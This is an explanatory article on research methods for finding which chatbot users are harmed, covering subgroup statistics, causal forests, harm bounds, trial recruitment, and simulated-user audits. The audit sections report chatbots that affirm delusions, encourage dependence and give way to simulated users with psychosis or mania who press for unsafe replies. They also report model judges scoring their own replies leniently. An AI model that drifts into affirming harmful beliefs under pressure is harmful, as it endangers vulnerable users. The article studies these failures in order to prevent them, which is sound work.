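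Data Colada, a blog about research methods, points out another common error, which is to conclude that two groups respond differently because the effect is significant in one and not in the other. Suppose that the 784 people are half skilled and half unskilled, and that the chatbot's estimated effect is 3.2 points in the skilled half (p = 0.04) and 2.2 in the unskilled half (p = 0.15). The interaction, which is the difference between these effects, is only 1 point, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance in most trials even if skill made no difference (p = 0.64). The trial would therefore be weak evidence that the chatbot helps only skilled users.

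### Letting the data choose the groups

The equation requires researchers to decide which traits to test. But a chatbot might harm only people who are, say, under 25, sleeping badly and new to AI, and nobody may have thought of that combination. A causal forest is a machine-learning method that searches for such groups. It works like this:

1. The program takes a random sample of the participants and divides it into two parts.
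2. In the first part, it tries many ways of splitting people in two, such as "scored below 9 on the AI literacy test". It keeps the split that best separates people with different treatment effects.
3. It splits each of the resulting groups again in the same way, until the groups become too small. The result is a tree, and the final groups are its leaves.
4. It sorts the people in the second part into the leaves. In each leaf, it subtracts the average outcome of those without the chatbot from the average outcome of those with it.
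5. It repeats all this with hundreds or thousands of different random samples, which gives a forest.
6. To estimate the effect for a particular kind of person, it combines the trees, giving the most weight to participants who often share a leaf with that kind of person.

Ordinary machine-learning methods forecast who will have high or low wellbeing, so they find predictors. A causal forest looks for moderators instead.

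The program uses different people in steps 2 and 4 because a split chosen for its large difference will look impressive even if the difference is due to chance. If a chatbot has exactly the same effect on everyone, and researchers test 20 unrelated traits that each divide the 784-person trial sample in half, there is a 64% chance that at least one interaction will be significant. The largest will typically be about 4.5 points, but the expected difference for the same trait in new participants is zero.

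*Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (2015) calls a tree "honest" if it uses each person's outcome either to choose the splits or to estimate the effects, but not both. Since each tree divides people up differently, everyone contributes to both tasks somewhere in the forest. The paper reports that honesty can make estimates more accurate and less biased. But it requires large samples, according to *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023), which cites simulated trials where forests that used the same outcomes for both tasks did better. Suppose a tree has 400 people left for step 4 and eight leaves. Each leaf then has about 25 people with the chatbot and 25 without it, and the standard error of its effect is more than 4 points when σ is 15. Averaging many trees makes the estimates steadier, but it can't make up for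 too small a sample.

Even an honest forest produces hypotheses that still need testing. Researchers who pick the group that seems worst affected are again choosing it because it looks extreme. A fairer check is to set aside a third of the participants at the start, fit the forest to the others, and use it to predict which of the people set aside the chatbot will harm. Researchers can then see whether, among those predicted to be harmed, people with the chatbot did worse than people without it. Testing the predictions in a new trial is better still.

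A forest also can't use information nobody collected. If a trial records age but not skill, the forest's estimates may suggest that the chatbot harms older people when the real problem is that more of them lacked skill.

### Which subgroup claims to believe

Medical researchers have struggled for decades with subgroup findings that later disappeared, and have developed checklists for judging such findings. *Systematic evaluation of subgroup analyses of inhaled treprostinil in pulmonary hypertension* describes one with ten questions about a trial's design, its analysis and the wider evidence, from which readers make their own overall judgment. The first questions in another checklist, ICEMAN, are whether the researchers correctly predicted the direction of the difference between subgroups, whether earlier evidence supports it, and whether a test for interaction makes chance an unlikely explanation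 (*Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics*).

Predicting the direction matters because people can explain almost any result afterwards. If a therapy chatbot worked better for people who had already been in therapy, researchers could say those people knew how to do the exercises. If it worked worse, they could say the exercises bored those people. If researchers write down one of these predictions before the trial, the results can show that they were wrong.

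Testing only a few traits also helps. With six independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 26%. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.008. But with the stricter threshold, they need about 50% more people to have the same chance of detecting a real difference, which they can avoid by testing skill alone.

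Researchers often don't follow these rules. In *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 356 plans for studies that combine the original data on every participant from several trials. Of these plans, 94% included tests for differences between groups, and the typical plan had six. Only 4% of those plans predicted the direction of any difference, and nearly half did not mention a test for interaction. Of 166 published reports, only 19% completely matched the tests in their original plans. Reports often left out planned tests without explaining why, so readers couldn't tell how many tests lay behind a significant result.

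Combining trials increases the sample, but it can make differences between trials look like differences between users. Suppose one trial recruited graduates and tested a good chatbot, while another recruited people with little education and tested a bad one. Comparing the two trials would make it seem that education protects users. Researchers can avoid this by comparing more and less educated people within each trial and then averaging the differences. Many don't, according to *Nonlinear effects and effect modification at the participant-level in IPD meta-analysis*, which also advises against cutting a continuous measure into groups. A test score from 0 to 20 contains more information than "skilled" or "unskilled", and a researcher who can choose where to divide people can try several cutoffs until one shows an effect.

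### Education and harm in online therapy

Some of the best evidence on who gets worse during digital treatment comes from online therapy programmes that are older than today's chatbots. *Does Internet-based guided-self-help for depression cause harm?* (Ebert, Donkin and colleagues, 2016) combined the original data from 18 randomised trials with 2,079 participants with depression. The treatment groups worked through online lessons, mostly based on cognitive behavioural therapy, with some support from a therapist or coach. The control groups were mostly on waiting lists.

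The researchers counted people as having deteriorated if their depression score rose by more than measurement error could plausibly explain, about 7.7 points on either of the two scales used. This happened to 3.4% of people in treatment and 7.6% in the control groups, so the treatment protected people on average, but the results differed by education.

| | Deteriorated with treatment | Deteriorated without it | Relative risk (95% interval) |
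|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a high school degree | 10.2% | 6.3% | 1.72 (0.53 to 5.61) |
| High school degree or more | 3.7% | 8.1% | 0.39 (0.22 to 0.68) |

The difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.03) and large. The ratio of their relative risks was 4.4, with a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 16. However, this does not show that the treatment harmed less educated people. Their relative risk of 1.72 could easily have arisen by chance, and its confidence interval includes a halving of their risk.

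Ebert and colleagues suggest that some people may have struggled with the lessons, because most self-help material requires advanced reading skills, and may have felt hopeless as a result. That would fit the hypothesis about user skill. But they also mention that less educated people may have lower incomes, poorer health and less social support, which are forms of vulnerability rather than lack of skill.

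The finding only partly passes the usual checks. The researchers tested the interaction, and two earlier studies had found that less educated people did worse in online treatment. But education was one of 12 characteristics they examined, and they reported no correction for multiple tests. If none of the 12 made a difference and the tests were independent, there would be a 31% chance of at least one result as strong as p = 0.03. Dividing 0.05 by 12 would have set the significance threshold at 0.004.

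Two later analyses did not find the same pattern. Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues (2018), in *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?*, pooled data on 3,805 people from 13 trials of programmes that people used without a therapist. The treatment again reduced deterioration, from 9.1% to 5.8%, but neither education nor any other characteristic they tested made a significant difference. If education mattered because the lessons were hard to follow, it should have mattered at least as much without a therapist.

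But of the 2,574 participants in the analysis whose education was known, only 260 had less than a high school degree. If they deteriorated at the same rate as everyone else, about 19 of them would have gotten worse, divided between treatment and control. A larger share of people also dropped out of treatment (28%) than out of the control groups (22%), and the researchers had to assume that those who left had fared like similar people who stayed. If people left because they were getting worse, the analysis would have missed some of the harm.

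*Modifiers of effectiveness and deterioration, and prognostic factors of adherence* (Ciharova, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2026) covers nine trials with 1,094 pregnant women and new mothers with depression. It found no evidence that education changed the treatment's effect on deterioration, but the estimate was imprecise (interaction odds ratio 0.90, 95% interval 0.49 to 1.63). The analysis compared women with and without a university education, and three-quarters of the women had one, so it provides little evidence about those who left school early.

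The three analyses give reason to test low education as a risk factor in chatbot trials, but they don't establish that it is one. They also didn't measure skill with technology. Ciharova and colleagues want future trials to record digital literacy and earlier experience with digital treatments, though mainly to learn who will keep using the treatments.

In the data from Ebert and colleagues, roughly one in three people improved substantially because of the treatment, and this rate was about the same for less educated people as for others. A researcher who looked only at improvement would have seen little difference between the groups. Ebert and colleagues therefore recommend looking for moderators of improvement and deterioration separately, instead of only testing what changes the average score. This recommendation holds whether or not the finding about education is real.

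### Are differences between people mostly noise?

People's moods change even without treatment. In the trials that Ebert and colleagues pooled, 7.6% of people in the control groups got markedly worse without the online therapy. So although some people in every trial get better and others get worse, this alone doesn't show that the treatment suited the first group and not the second.

A sceptic could go further and argue that people respond to a treatment fairly similarly and that most apparent differences are noise. On this view, researchers find "vulnerable subgroups" because they search through random variation until something turns up. Gelman warns that exploratory interactions may be just such noise. Research on online therapy gives this view some support, since one significant result out of 12 did not reappear in two later analyses.

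The sceptic could also point to the spread of people's wellbeing scores. A chatbot that changed everyone's wellbeing by the same amount would leave the spread unchanged, while one that helped some people and harmed others would usually widen it. So if scores are similarly spread out with and without the chatbot, its effects would seem to be similar from person to person.

That argument is weaker than it looks. Take the invented chatbot that raises wellbeing by 3 points in 80% of its users and lowers it by 5 in the rest. The standard deviation of these effects is 3.2. Suppose that scores without the chatbot have a standard deviation of 15, and that the effect on people is unrelated to how they would otherwise have felt. The standard deviation with the chatbot will be

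√(15² + 3.2²) = 15.3.

Reliably distinguishing a spread of 15.3 from one of 15 would take a trial with about 16,000 people in each group. A chatbot can therefore harm a fifth of its users without a visible change in the spread. The spread could even shrink if the chatbot mainly helped people who would otherwise have been unhappiest.

Failing to find moderators is also only weak evidence that none exist, because most trials are small and test only traits that are easy to record. Gelman wants researchers to accept a large amount of uncertainty about interactions, rather than assume they are zero or expect a clear yes or no from trials that can barely detect an average effect.

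Much of this disagreement is about how large differences between people are likely to be before anyone has seen the data. Bayesian methods make that assumption explicit. Suppose that a trial estimates the interaction between skill and a chatbot at 8 points, with a standard error of 4. A sceptic expects interactions to be around zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The sceptic should multiply the estimate by

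2²/(2² + 4²) = 0.2,

and conclude that the interaction is probably about 1.6 points. Someone who thinks that chatbots affect people very differently might use a standard deviation of 6 instead, and would conclude that it is about 5.5. If a larger trial gives the same estimate with a standard error of 1, the two will arrive at 6.4 and 7.8, which is close enough to agree on what to do.

The sceptic's prior seems more reasonable for a trait found by searching through 20 others. It is harder to defend for skill with a chatbot that leaves users to decide what to ask and what to believe, because there are specific reasons to expect skill to matter. But less skilled people sometimes gain more from AI, so a reasonable prior should allow for an interaction of either sign.

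### How many people were harmed?

A large enough trial can estimate a chatbot's average effect, and its effect in each measurable group, to any desired precision. But it can't show how many individuals the chatbot harmed, because no one can observe how the same person fares both with and without it (Kallus, 2022, *What's the Harm?*).

Suppose that people do either well or badly, and that 50% do well without a chatbot and 60% with it. A person is harmed if they would have done well without the chatbot but do badly with it. The table shows two very different populations that would produce these results.

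| | If nobody is harmed | If as many as possible are harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Do well either way | 50% | 10% |
| Do well only with the chatbot (helped) | 10% | 50% |
| Do well only without it (harmed) | 0% | 40% |
| Do badly either way | 40% | 0% |

In both columns, 50% do well without the chatbot and 60% with it. A trial would give the same results for both, even with a million participants. The share harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 40%, but no higher, because only 40% do badly with the chatbot.

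A change can harm some people even if its average effect is zero. Kallus gives the example of a population where each person's outcomes with and without a treatment are like two separate coin tosses. Half the people would do well with the treatment and half would do well without it, so the average effect is zero. But the treatment harms the quarter who would do well only without it, and helps the quarter who would do well only with it.

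Information about people can narrow the range. If μ₀ is the share of a group that does well without the chatbot and μ₁ the share that does well with it, the share of the group that is harmed lies between

max(μ₀ − μ₁, 0) and min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁).

If fewer people do well with the chatbot than without it, the difference is the lower limit on the number harmed. Everyone who is harmed does well without the chatbot and badly with it, so the upper limit is the smaller of the number who do well without it and the number who do badly with it. Researchers calculate this range for each group and then average the ranges.

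Suppose half the people in the example are skilled, and the chatbot raises the share of them who do well from 50% to 80%. Among the unskilled half, the share falls from 50% to 40%. The overall figures are the same as before, but the ranges are now as follows.

| | Do well without the chatbot | Do well with it | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 50% | 80% | 0 to 20% |
| Unskilled | 50% | 40% | 10 to 50% |
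| Everyone | 50% | 60% | 5 to 35% |

Measuring skill narrows the possible share of people harmed by the chatbot from 0–40% to 5–35%. The lower limit matters most, because it means that at least 5% of people must be worse off with the chatbot, even though it helps on average. The researchers would still need enough data to show that the fall among unskilled people wasn't due to chance. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40%, they would need about 770 unskilled participants.

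Kallus applied the method to a French trial that compared standard unemployment benefits with job counselling from public or private providers. On average, slightly more people found work within six months with public counselling than with private counselling, so switching people from private to public counselling might have seemed harmless. The lower limit on the share of people harmed by that switch was zero when calculated without their characteristics, but above zero when those were included, even after allowing for chance. The effect must therefore have varied between people in this trial, with some who would have found a job with private counselling remaining unemployed with public counselling.

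The range narrows more when the recorded traits predict people's outcomes better. In a simulation, the range stayed at 0 to 50% when the traits predicted nothing, and shrank towards a single value of 25% as their predictions improved. In the French data the traits were fairly uninformative, so the range narrowed only a little. This is another reason to measure skill with a good test.

The range can also be narrow when the bad outcome is rare. Only 3.4% of people in the online therapy trials deteriorated with treatment, so the treatment can't have caused more than 3.4% to deteriorate. Among less educated people, 10.2% deteriorated with treatment and 6.3% without it. The upper limit for them was therefore 10.2%, and the lower limit would be the difference, 3.8% before rounding, but that difference could be due to chance. Trials can therefore put a useful upper limit on serious harm if they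 report how many people got much worse, not just average scores.

The upper limit on the share of people harmed applies only to the outcome measured. Someone whose depression score barely changed could still have become dependent on a chatbot or stopped seeing friends. The calculation also doesn't identify which individuals were harmed. Kallus suggests starting with groups for whom the average effect is negative, but some people in those groups will have benefited, and some people in other groups will have been harmed. The range also applies only to the kind of people who took part, so if a trial turned vulnerable people away, the share harmed among all users could be higher than the upper limit.

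## Testing models against profiles of different users

Chatbot trials often exclude suicidal or psychotic people, but researchers can still test how a chatbot responds to them in two ways without human subjects. They can judge how safe a single reply would be for different users. They can also have a simulated user, a language model playing a person with a given profile, hold a whole conversation with the chatbot. Both methods measure the chatbot's behavior but can't show how people feel a month later.

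### Judging one reply for many users

In the study by Kempermann and colleagues, the safety rating of advice fell from 5 out of 7 to 3 when the model rating it was told that the user was highly vulnerable. With the help of language models, the researchers turned 2,700 Reddit posts about health and money into general questions, six on each of eight subjects, such as managing debt and buying a home. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them.

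People who said they had worked in healthcare or financial advice then invented the users. For each subject, they described clients of low, medium and high vulnerability and filled in 14 details about each, such as income and debt. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once. OpenAI's o3 rated the answers, with instructions to consider how likely harm was, how serious it would be and whether the answer included adequate safeguards.

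Profiles of less vulnerable people made less difference to the scores. At low vulnerability, answers scored 5 to 6. At medium vulnerability, scores for health answers fell by about a point and scores for financial answers hardly changed.

The rating without a profile could still be correct on average. Suppose that 70% of users have low vulnerability, 20% medium and 10% high, and that the answers deserve ratings of 5.5, 4.5 and 3 for these groups. The average is then

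0.70 × 5.5 + 0.20 × 4.5 + 0.10 × 3 = 5.05.

The average score of 5 would be accurate, but a developer who saw only that score would not know that the answers were somewhat unsafe for one user in ten.

Users might close this gap by mentioning their circumstances. To test this, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the user to each question and collected new answers. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose, but even with five facts they were still just under 4, about a point below the rating without a profile. Scores for other users changed little.

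Some questions included the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety, and others included the facts that regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts for health and 3.75 for finance, which is probably why it made no significant difference which set was used. This overlap suggests that ordinary people have a good idea of which personal details matter, at least when they have a list of 14 to rank. It is harder to think of those details unprompted, and many participants in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues left out important symptoms.

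All the safety ratings came from one model, o3, and Kempermann and colleagues did not formally validate them against human experts. They refined o3's instructions until its reasoning seemed consistent. But o3 might lower its rating for almost any answer when a client's profile mentions debt, illness and isolation. Researchers could test this by having an experienced adviser write answers specifically for the highly vulnerable clients. If o3 also rated those answers at 3, the drop in ratings would be due more to o3 than to the quality of the chatbots' advice.

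### Simulated users in distress

Judging single replies can't detect a chatbot that starts sensibly and gives in after five messages. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, tested whole conversations with a system called SIM-VAIL. Its simulated users had one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. Each also had one of six aims. They wanted the chatbot to

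- confirm a belief,
- give reassurance that would help them avoid something,
- become emotionally close to them,
- play down their symptoms,
- approve or help with a risky plan, or
- treat suffering or an extreme mental state as admirable.

This made 30 profiles. Each one talked to nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, with instructions to stay in character and look for ways to provoke an unsafe reply, but not to ask for step-by-step help with self-harm, violence or crime. A conversation ended when Sonnet judged that it had succeeded, or after ten exchanges. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored the chatbot from 1 to 10 on 39 measures of its behaviour, 13 of which concerned mental health. These included agreeing with harmful beliefs, encouraging dependence and an overall score for concerning behaviour.

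Overall scores were worst for users with psychosis or mania and best for those with OCD. They were also worse when users wanted closeness, help with a risky plan or admiration for an extreme state than when they wanted reassurance. The combination of condition and goal mattered too. For example, chatbots generally did well with users who had OCD, but less well when those users wanted closeness or help with something risky.

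Simulated adults in good mental health who had the same six aims received less concerning replies. Part of this difference comes from the test's design, because a healthy adult has no delusion for a chatbot to endorse.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Since Claude models had also played the users and judged the conversations, the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles, and Claude's score rose to 1.9. They concluded that using models from the same family did not explain Claude's lead, but they compared its new score with the other chatbots' old scores. Retesting all nine would have been fairer, especially since a separate check found that models judged their own replies more leniently than other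 models did. All nine chatbots date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is now less useful than the method.

Replies became more concerning as conversations went on, most steeply with mania and psychosis. To find out why, the researchers went back to the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation and rewrote the user message that prompted it. The new message kept the same person, situation and tone but put less pressure on the chatbot. The chatbot's reply to it was much less concerning than a new reply to the original message.

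The same vulnerable person can therefore get a safer answer by phrasing things differently, which fits the hypothesis that skill protects users. But somebody in a manic episode is unlikely to be able to do this. The researchers also tried rewriting the chatbot's concerning reply, which required nothing of the user and made the chatbot's replies over the next five exchanges about 0.4 points less concerning on average.

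To validate the scores, 27 doctors rated 375 individual exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two doctors. The model therefore agreed with a doctor about as well as another doctor would, but this is a weak standard because the doctors disagreed so much. None of the doctors listed psychiatry as their specialty, although 17 listed no specialty. A psychiatrist who scored 270 whole conversations agreed more closely with the model (0.73), but had also built the test.

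The doctors considered 80% of the simulated users' messages at least broadly plausible. However, they read each message separately, and a series of plausible messages can form an implausible conversation. They also did not judge how many people would write such messages. Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate the profiles to real patients.

They describe their results as a "risk floor", meaning that the true risk is at least as high. This seems doubtful, because their simulated users were trying to provoke a failure and most people with depression are not. But real conversations can last months rather than ten exchanges. The scores show what these chatbots will do under pressure, but not how often they do it. The same caution applies to other tests that use simulated patients, such as the one in *VERA-MH* by Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), most of whom work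 for the mental health company Spring Health.

### How companion chatbots reply to real people

Real transcripts avoid the problem of unrealistic users. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 47,000 messages from conversations with GPT-4.1 and two companion platforms, Character.AI and Replika. Users of the companion platforms donated their conversations, while 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks as part of a study.

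A language model sorted users' messages into five types, such as distress about an event or distress from within. It sorted replies into seven, such as advice, follow-up questions and agreement with a belief. The researchers then estimated

π(a | s),

the probability that a chatbot gives a reply of type a to a message of type s. They did this separately for each chatbot, week and group of users.

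When people expressed distress that came from within, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to offer advice or practical help, and 30 points more likely than Replika. But the chatbots had different users, which may explain some of the gap.

GPT-4.1 became less likely over time to ask a follow-up question about this kind of distress. The probability fell by about 8 points a week, or 25 points between the first week and the fourth. Instead, the model increasingly set limits or referred people elsewhere. This could hurt less skilled users most, since they may not mention important facts unless a chatbot asks. But the change could also be harmless, because this version of GPT-4.1 remembered earlier conversations and may have had less left to ask.

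The chatbots treated users with more depression, anxiety and loneliness differently, but not in a consistent direction. GPT-4.1 asked these users fewer questions than it asked others when they were upset about an event. Replika asked them more questions when their distress came from within, and agreed with their beliefs less often. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory, and only differences related to the topic of conversation remained significant after their strictest correction for multiple tests. They also compared users by age, gender and attachment to the chatbot, but not by AI literacy or experience of therapy.

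### Simulated users are too good at being users

Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o in place of the human participants. They told GPT-4o that it was a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it one of the ten scenarios and had it consult one of the same three chatbots. They ran each of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot ten times.

The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. People using the same chatbots did so less than 44.2% and 34.5% of the time, respectively.

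In 26 of the 30 combinations, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right course of action or all chose a wrong one. If each had an independent 57.3% chance of being right, this would happen in only about 0.4% of combinations (0.573¹⁰ + 0.427¹⁰). Some agreement is natural because some scenarios are easier than others, but these ten patients were hardly more informative than one, and a researcher could not learn from them which users struggle. Bean and colleagues gave every patient the same instructions, so a range of profiles would probably have added some variety.

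The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. When the simulated patients' score for choosing a course of action was 10 points higher in one scenario than in another, the human score was only 2 to 3 points higher on average. The simulated and human scores for naming conditions were unrelated.

Simulated customers have similar faults. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that AI customer service agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people but up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated customers volunteered everything the agent needed to know, put up with its mistakes and stayed polite. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 15.3% of real people's. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators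 with real users on coding and writing tasks and found that none came close to reproducing the range of people's behaviour.

Giving a simulated user a detailed profile does not necessarily make it more realistic. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) tested a chatbot that helps people choose an antidepressant and found that 96.6% of the medical facts that simulated patients mentioned matched their profiles. The simulated patients were therefore consistent with their profiles, but a real patient might be too embarrassed to mention many of the same facts. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that models playing beginners reasoned too smoothly, and that giving them more context made this worse.

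The gap can be large even in a simple task. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) had models take reading tests as Norwegian pupils aged 10 or 11, and told them that such a pupil may not always answer correctly. Real pupils of about that age got 68.7% of the questions right, while the models got between 95.6% and 98.5%. Random guessing produced a range of scores closer to the children's than any model did.

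Balog and Bakken got better results by limiting the models' memory. A model read the text, wrote down at most four facts and then answered the questions from those facts alone. For one model, Llama-3.3-70B, this reduced the gap between its average score and the pupils' average from 27.9 points to 3.7. But the simulated pupils still found different questions difficult than real pupils did. The correlation in question difficulty between simulated and real pupils was only 0.30, compared with 0.90 between two groups of real pupils. If a simulated user in a safety test makes a realistic number of mistakes but not the ones real users make, the test could miss the situations in which a chatbot needs to step in.

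### Checking simulated novices against real ones

Researchers can base simulated users on records of what people do. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model trained partly on simulated conversations. Each simulated member of the public revealed little, some or all of the relevant information in the first message, with probabilities based on 10,965 real conversations with chatbots. This should produce a realistic share of users who say too little, but it doesn't link saying too little to low literacy or any other trait.

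*KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated novices with real ones directly. Its simulator divides a topic into concepts, some of which a user has to understand before others. For each concept, it tracks whether the simulated user is unaware of it, struggles with it, partly understands it or knows it well. The user can't mention a concept they are unaware of. A good explanation moves them up one level, but only if they have the necessary background and the chatbot hasn't introduced too much at once.

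The researchers used a ten-question test to classify real people as novice, intermediate or advanced, and recorded 705 conversations in which these people used different chatbots to learn about mathematics or specialist subjects. They then checked whether simulated users at the same level favoured the same chatbots. Where people's results clearly differed between two chatbots, the simulation ranked the two in the same order in 53 of 72 comparisons overall and 23 of 25 for novices. For intermediate users learning mathematics, it did no better than chance.

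The results for novices are encouraging, but a simpler simulator might do nearly as well. On the one measure that allowed a comparison, the new simulator matched people in 17 of 22 cases, and a model given only a written profile and a list of what the user knew matched them in 16.

Lee and colleagues then used the simulator to compare nine models and concluded that the best one depends on the user's level. DeepSeek V4 taught novices the most but overloaded them more than almost any other model, while Gemini 3.1 Pro taught them less and overloaded them least. But this conclusion depends on the measure. By average rank across all four measures, Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for first among novices, came first among advanced users, and fell behind only among intermediate users, for whom the simulator was least reliable in mathematics.

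The simulator measures learning rather than harm. Its simulated users never forget what they have learned, and it hardly models frustration or boredom, which matter a great deal when someone wants emotional support. Lee and colleagues warn against using it as a substitute for studies with people.

### Varying skill and vulnerability separately

Most tests that use profiles of at-risk users vary how vulnerable the users are but not how skilled they are. SIM-VAIL does not include skilled and unskilled versions of each user, and Kempermann and colleagues treated low technical literacy as one sign of vulnerability.

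Some medical benchmarks vary the user's skill. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) uses 200 medical cases and keeps the clinical facts fixed while changing how familiar patients are with the subject, how much they trust the chatbot and how readily they volunteer information. In *DischargeBench* (2026), simulated patients leaving hospital have either high or low health literacy, and those with low literacy hide their confusion by nodding or agreeing. *DischargeSim* comes closest to varying both skill and vulnerability. It sets health literacy and education separately from whether the patient is calm, anxious or avoidant, although an anxious patient is not necessarily vulnerable.

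Language models that simulate users tend to play articulate people who volunteer information, so tests with vulnerable profiles may mostly cover vulnerable people who are good at explaining themselves. The invented figures below, which give the share of conversations that end with safe advice, illustrate why this matters.

| | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 90% | 80% |
| Unskilled | 80% | 40% |

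If researchers simulated only skilled users, they would find that vulnerability lowers the share by 10 points, but among unskilled users it lowers the share by 40 points.

To test both, researchers could write four versions of the woman who wonders whether to stop taking her antidepressant, all with the same drug, dose and symptoms. Two live alone and were suicidal last year, while the other two have a supportive family and have never been suicidal. One woman in each pair is a skilled user who gives the relevant details and questions anything that doesn't fit. The other asks "should I stop taking my tablets?" and says little more unless the chatbot asks.

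The simulated difference in skill should be based on how real people behave. Researchers could give a few hundred volunteers a good test of AI literacy, have them put the same problem to a chatbot, and count how often high and low scorers leave out the dose or accept a wrong answer. A separate program would then decide what each simulated woman leaves out, so that the model playing her couldn't reveal it. Since Bean and colleagues' ten simulated patients behaved almost like a single patient, it would also be better to write profiles of many different women for each of the four groups than to run the same conversation many times.

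Clinicians who knew each woman's circumstances would rate a sample of the conversations, and a model could rate the rest if its ratings matched theirs. Researchers would then compare the effect of skill in the vulnerable and non-vulnerable groups. In the example, the effect is 40 points in one group and 10 in the other, so the interaction is 30 points. They could also repeat the study with a chatbot designed to ask about missing facts. If that brought the unskilled women's results close to the skilled women's, developers could protect people without teaching them anything.

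Researchers can make a simulated user more skilled while leaving everything else about the user unchanged, which they can't do with human participants in a trial. Any consistent difference in the chatbot's replies must then come from what the user writes.

The simulation could not show whether a real woman would follow the advice. Before relying on the results, researchers should have real people with high and low scores on a skill test play the same woman and consult the same chatbots. If the low scorers make much worse decisions than the simulated unskilled women, the simulation makes the chatbots look safer than they are.

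## Recruiting and following the users most at risk

Researchers can't observe real harm, such as a woman stopping her tablets, in simulated users. To find out whether a chatbot harms less skilled users, they have to recruit such people, give the chatbot to some of them, and keep in touch with all of them, including those who give up after a day.

### Finding less skilled users

Researchers have to test skill before the first conversation, and should record vulnerability then too, using separate questions. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 3,843 adolescents in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later depression or anxiety. Researchers who asked about depression only at the end could easily conclude that dependence had led to it.

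Less skilled people can be hard to reach. A website for paid studies will attract few people who struggle with websites, so it would be better to send letters to randomly chosen addresses, or to recruit in libraries and doctors' waiting rooms.

Researchers also shouldn't advertise only for people who want emotional support. The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, has collected almost 450 stories of delusions linked to AI. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, estimates that only about 5% of these conversations began with someone seeking therapy (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*). People chose to submit these stories, so the figure is rough. But of nine people interviewed separately who had been through a delusional spiral, more than half had first used the chatbot for practical tasks, mainly work.

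If 10% of the population is less skilled, a random sample of 2,000 people will include about 200 of them. Researchers can instead set a target for each skill level and give less skilled people more than their share of the places. This is stratified recruitment with oversampling. If half of each group gets the chatbot and outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, the estimated effect in a group of n people has a standard error of 2/√n. The average effect for the population is

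0.1 × effect on less skilled people + 0.9 × effect on skilled people,

and its standard error is √(0.1² × SE₁² + 0.9² × SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors for the two groups.

| Less skilled participants | Skilled participants | 95% margin for less skilled people | Standard error of the population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,800 | ±0.28 | 0.045 |
| 600 | 1,400 | ±0.16 | 0.049 |
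| 1,000 | 1,000 | ±0.12 | 0.057 |

Researchers would probably miss a harm of 0.2 standard deviations with 200 less skilled people, but would probably detect it with 1,000. However, recruiting 1,000 would make their estimate of the population average only as precise as one from about 1,220 people recruited at random. The middle row is a good compromise, with three-quarters of the gain in precision for less skilled people and about a third of the loss for the population average.

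The results need to be weighted by each group's share of the population, which is 0.1 for less skilled people and 0.9 for everyone else. If a chatbot lowers wellbeing by 0.30 in the first group and raises it by 0.20 in the second, its average effect is +0.15. Researchers who recruited 1,000 people from each group and averaged the results without weighting them would report −0.05.

Oversampling also requires testing at least 10,000 people to find 1,000 less skilled ones, and the test will misclassify some of them. If it classifies 90% of each group correctly, it will label 900 of the 1,000 less skilled people as less skilled, but also 900 of the 9,000 skilled ones. Half of the people labeled less skilled would then be skilled, and the measured harm would shrink from 0.30 to 0.05. If everyone labeled less skilled took a second, different test that was equally accurate, 90% of those who did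 badly on both would be less skilled, provided the two tests' errors were unrelated.

### Keeping the groups comparable

Researchers should randomise separately within each skill level, so that half of each group gets the chatbot. Coin flips would split a group of 1,000 almost evenly anyway. But they could easily give the chatbot to 25 out of 40 less skilled people who had recently been suicidal, so small high-risk groups are worth balancing too.

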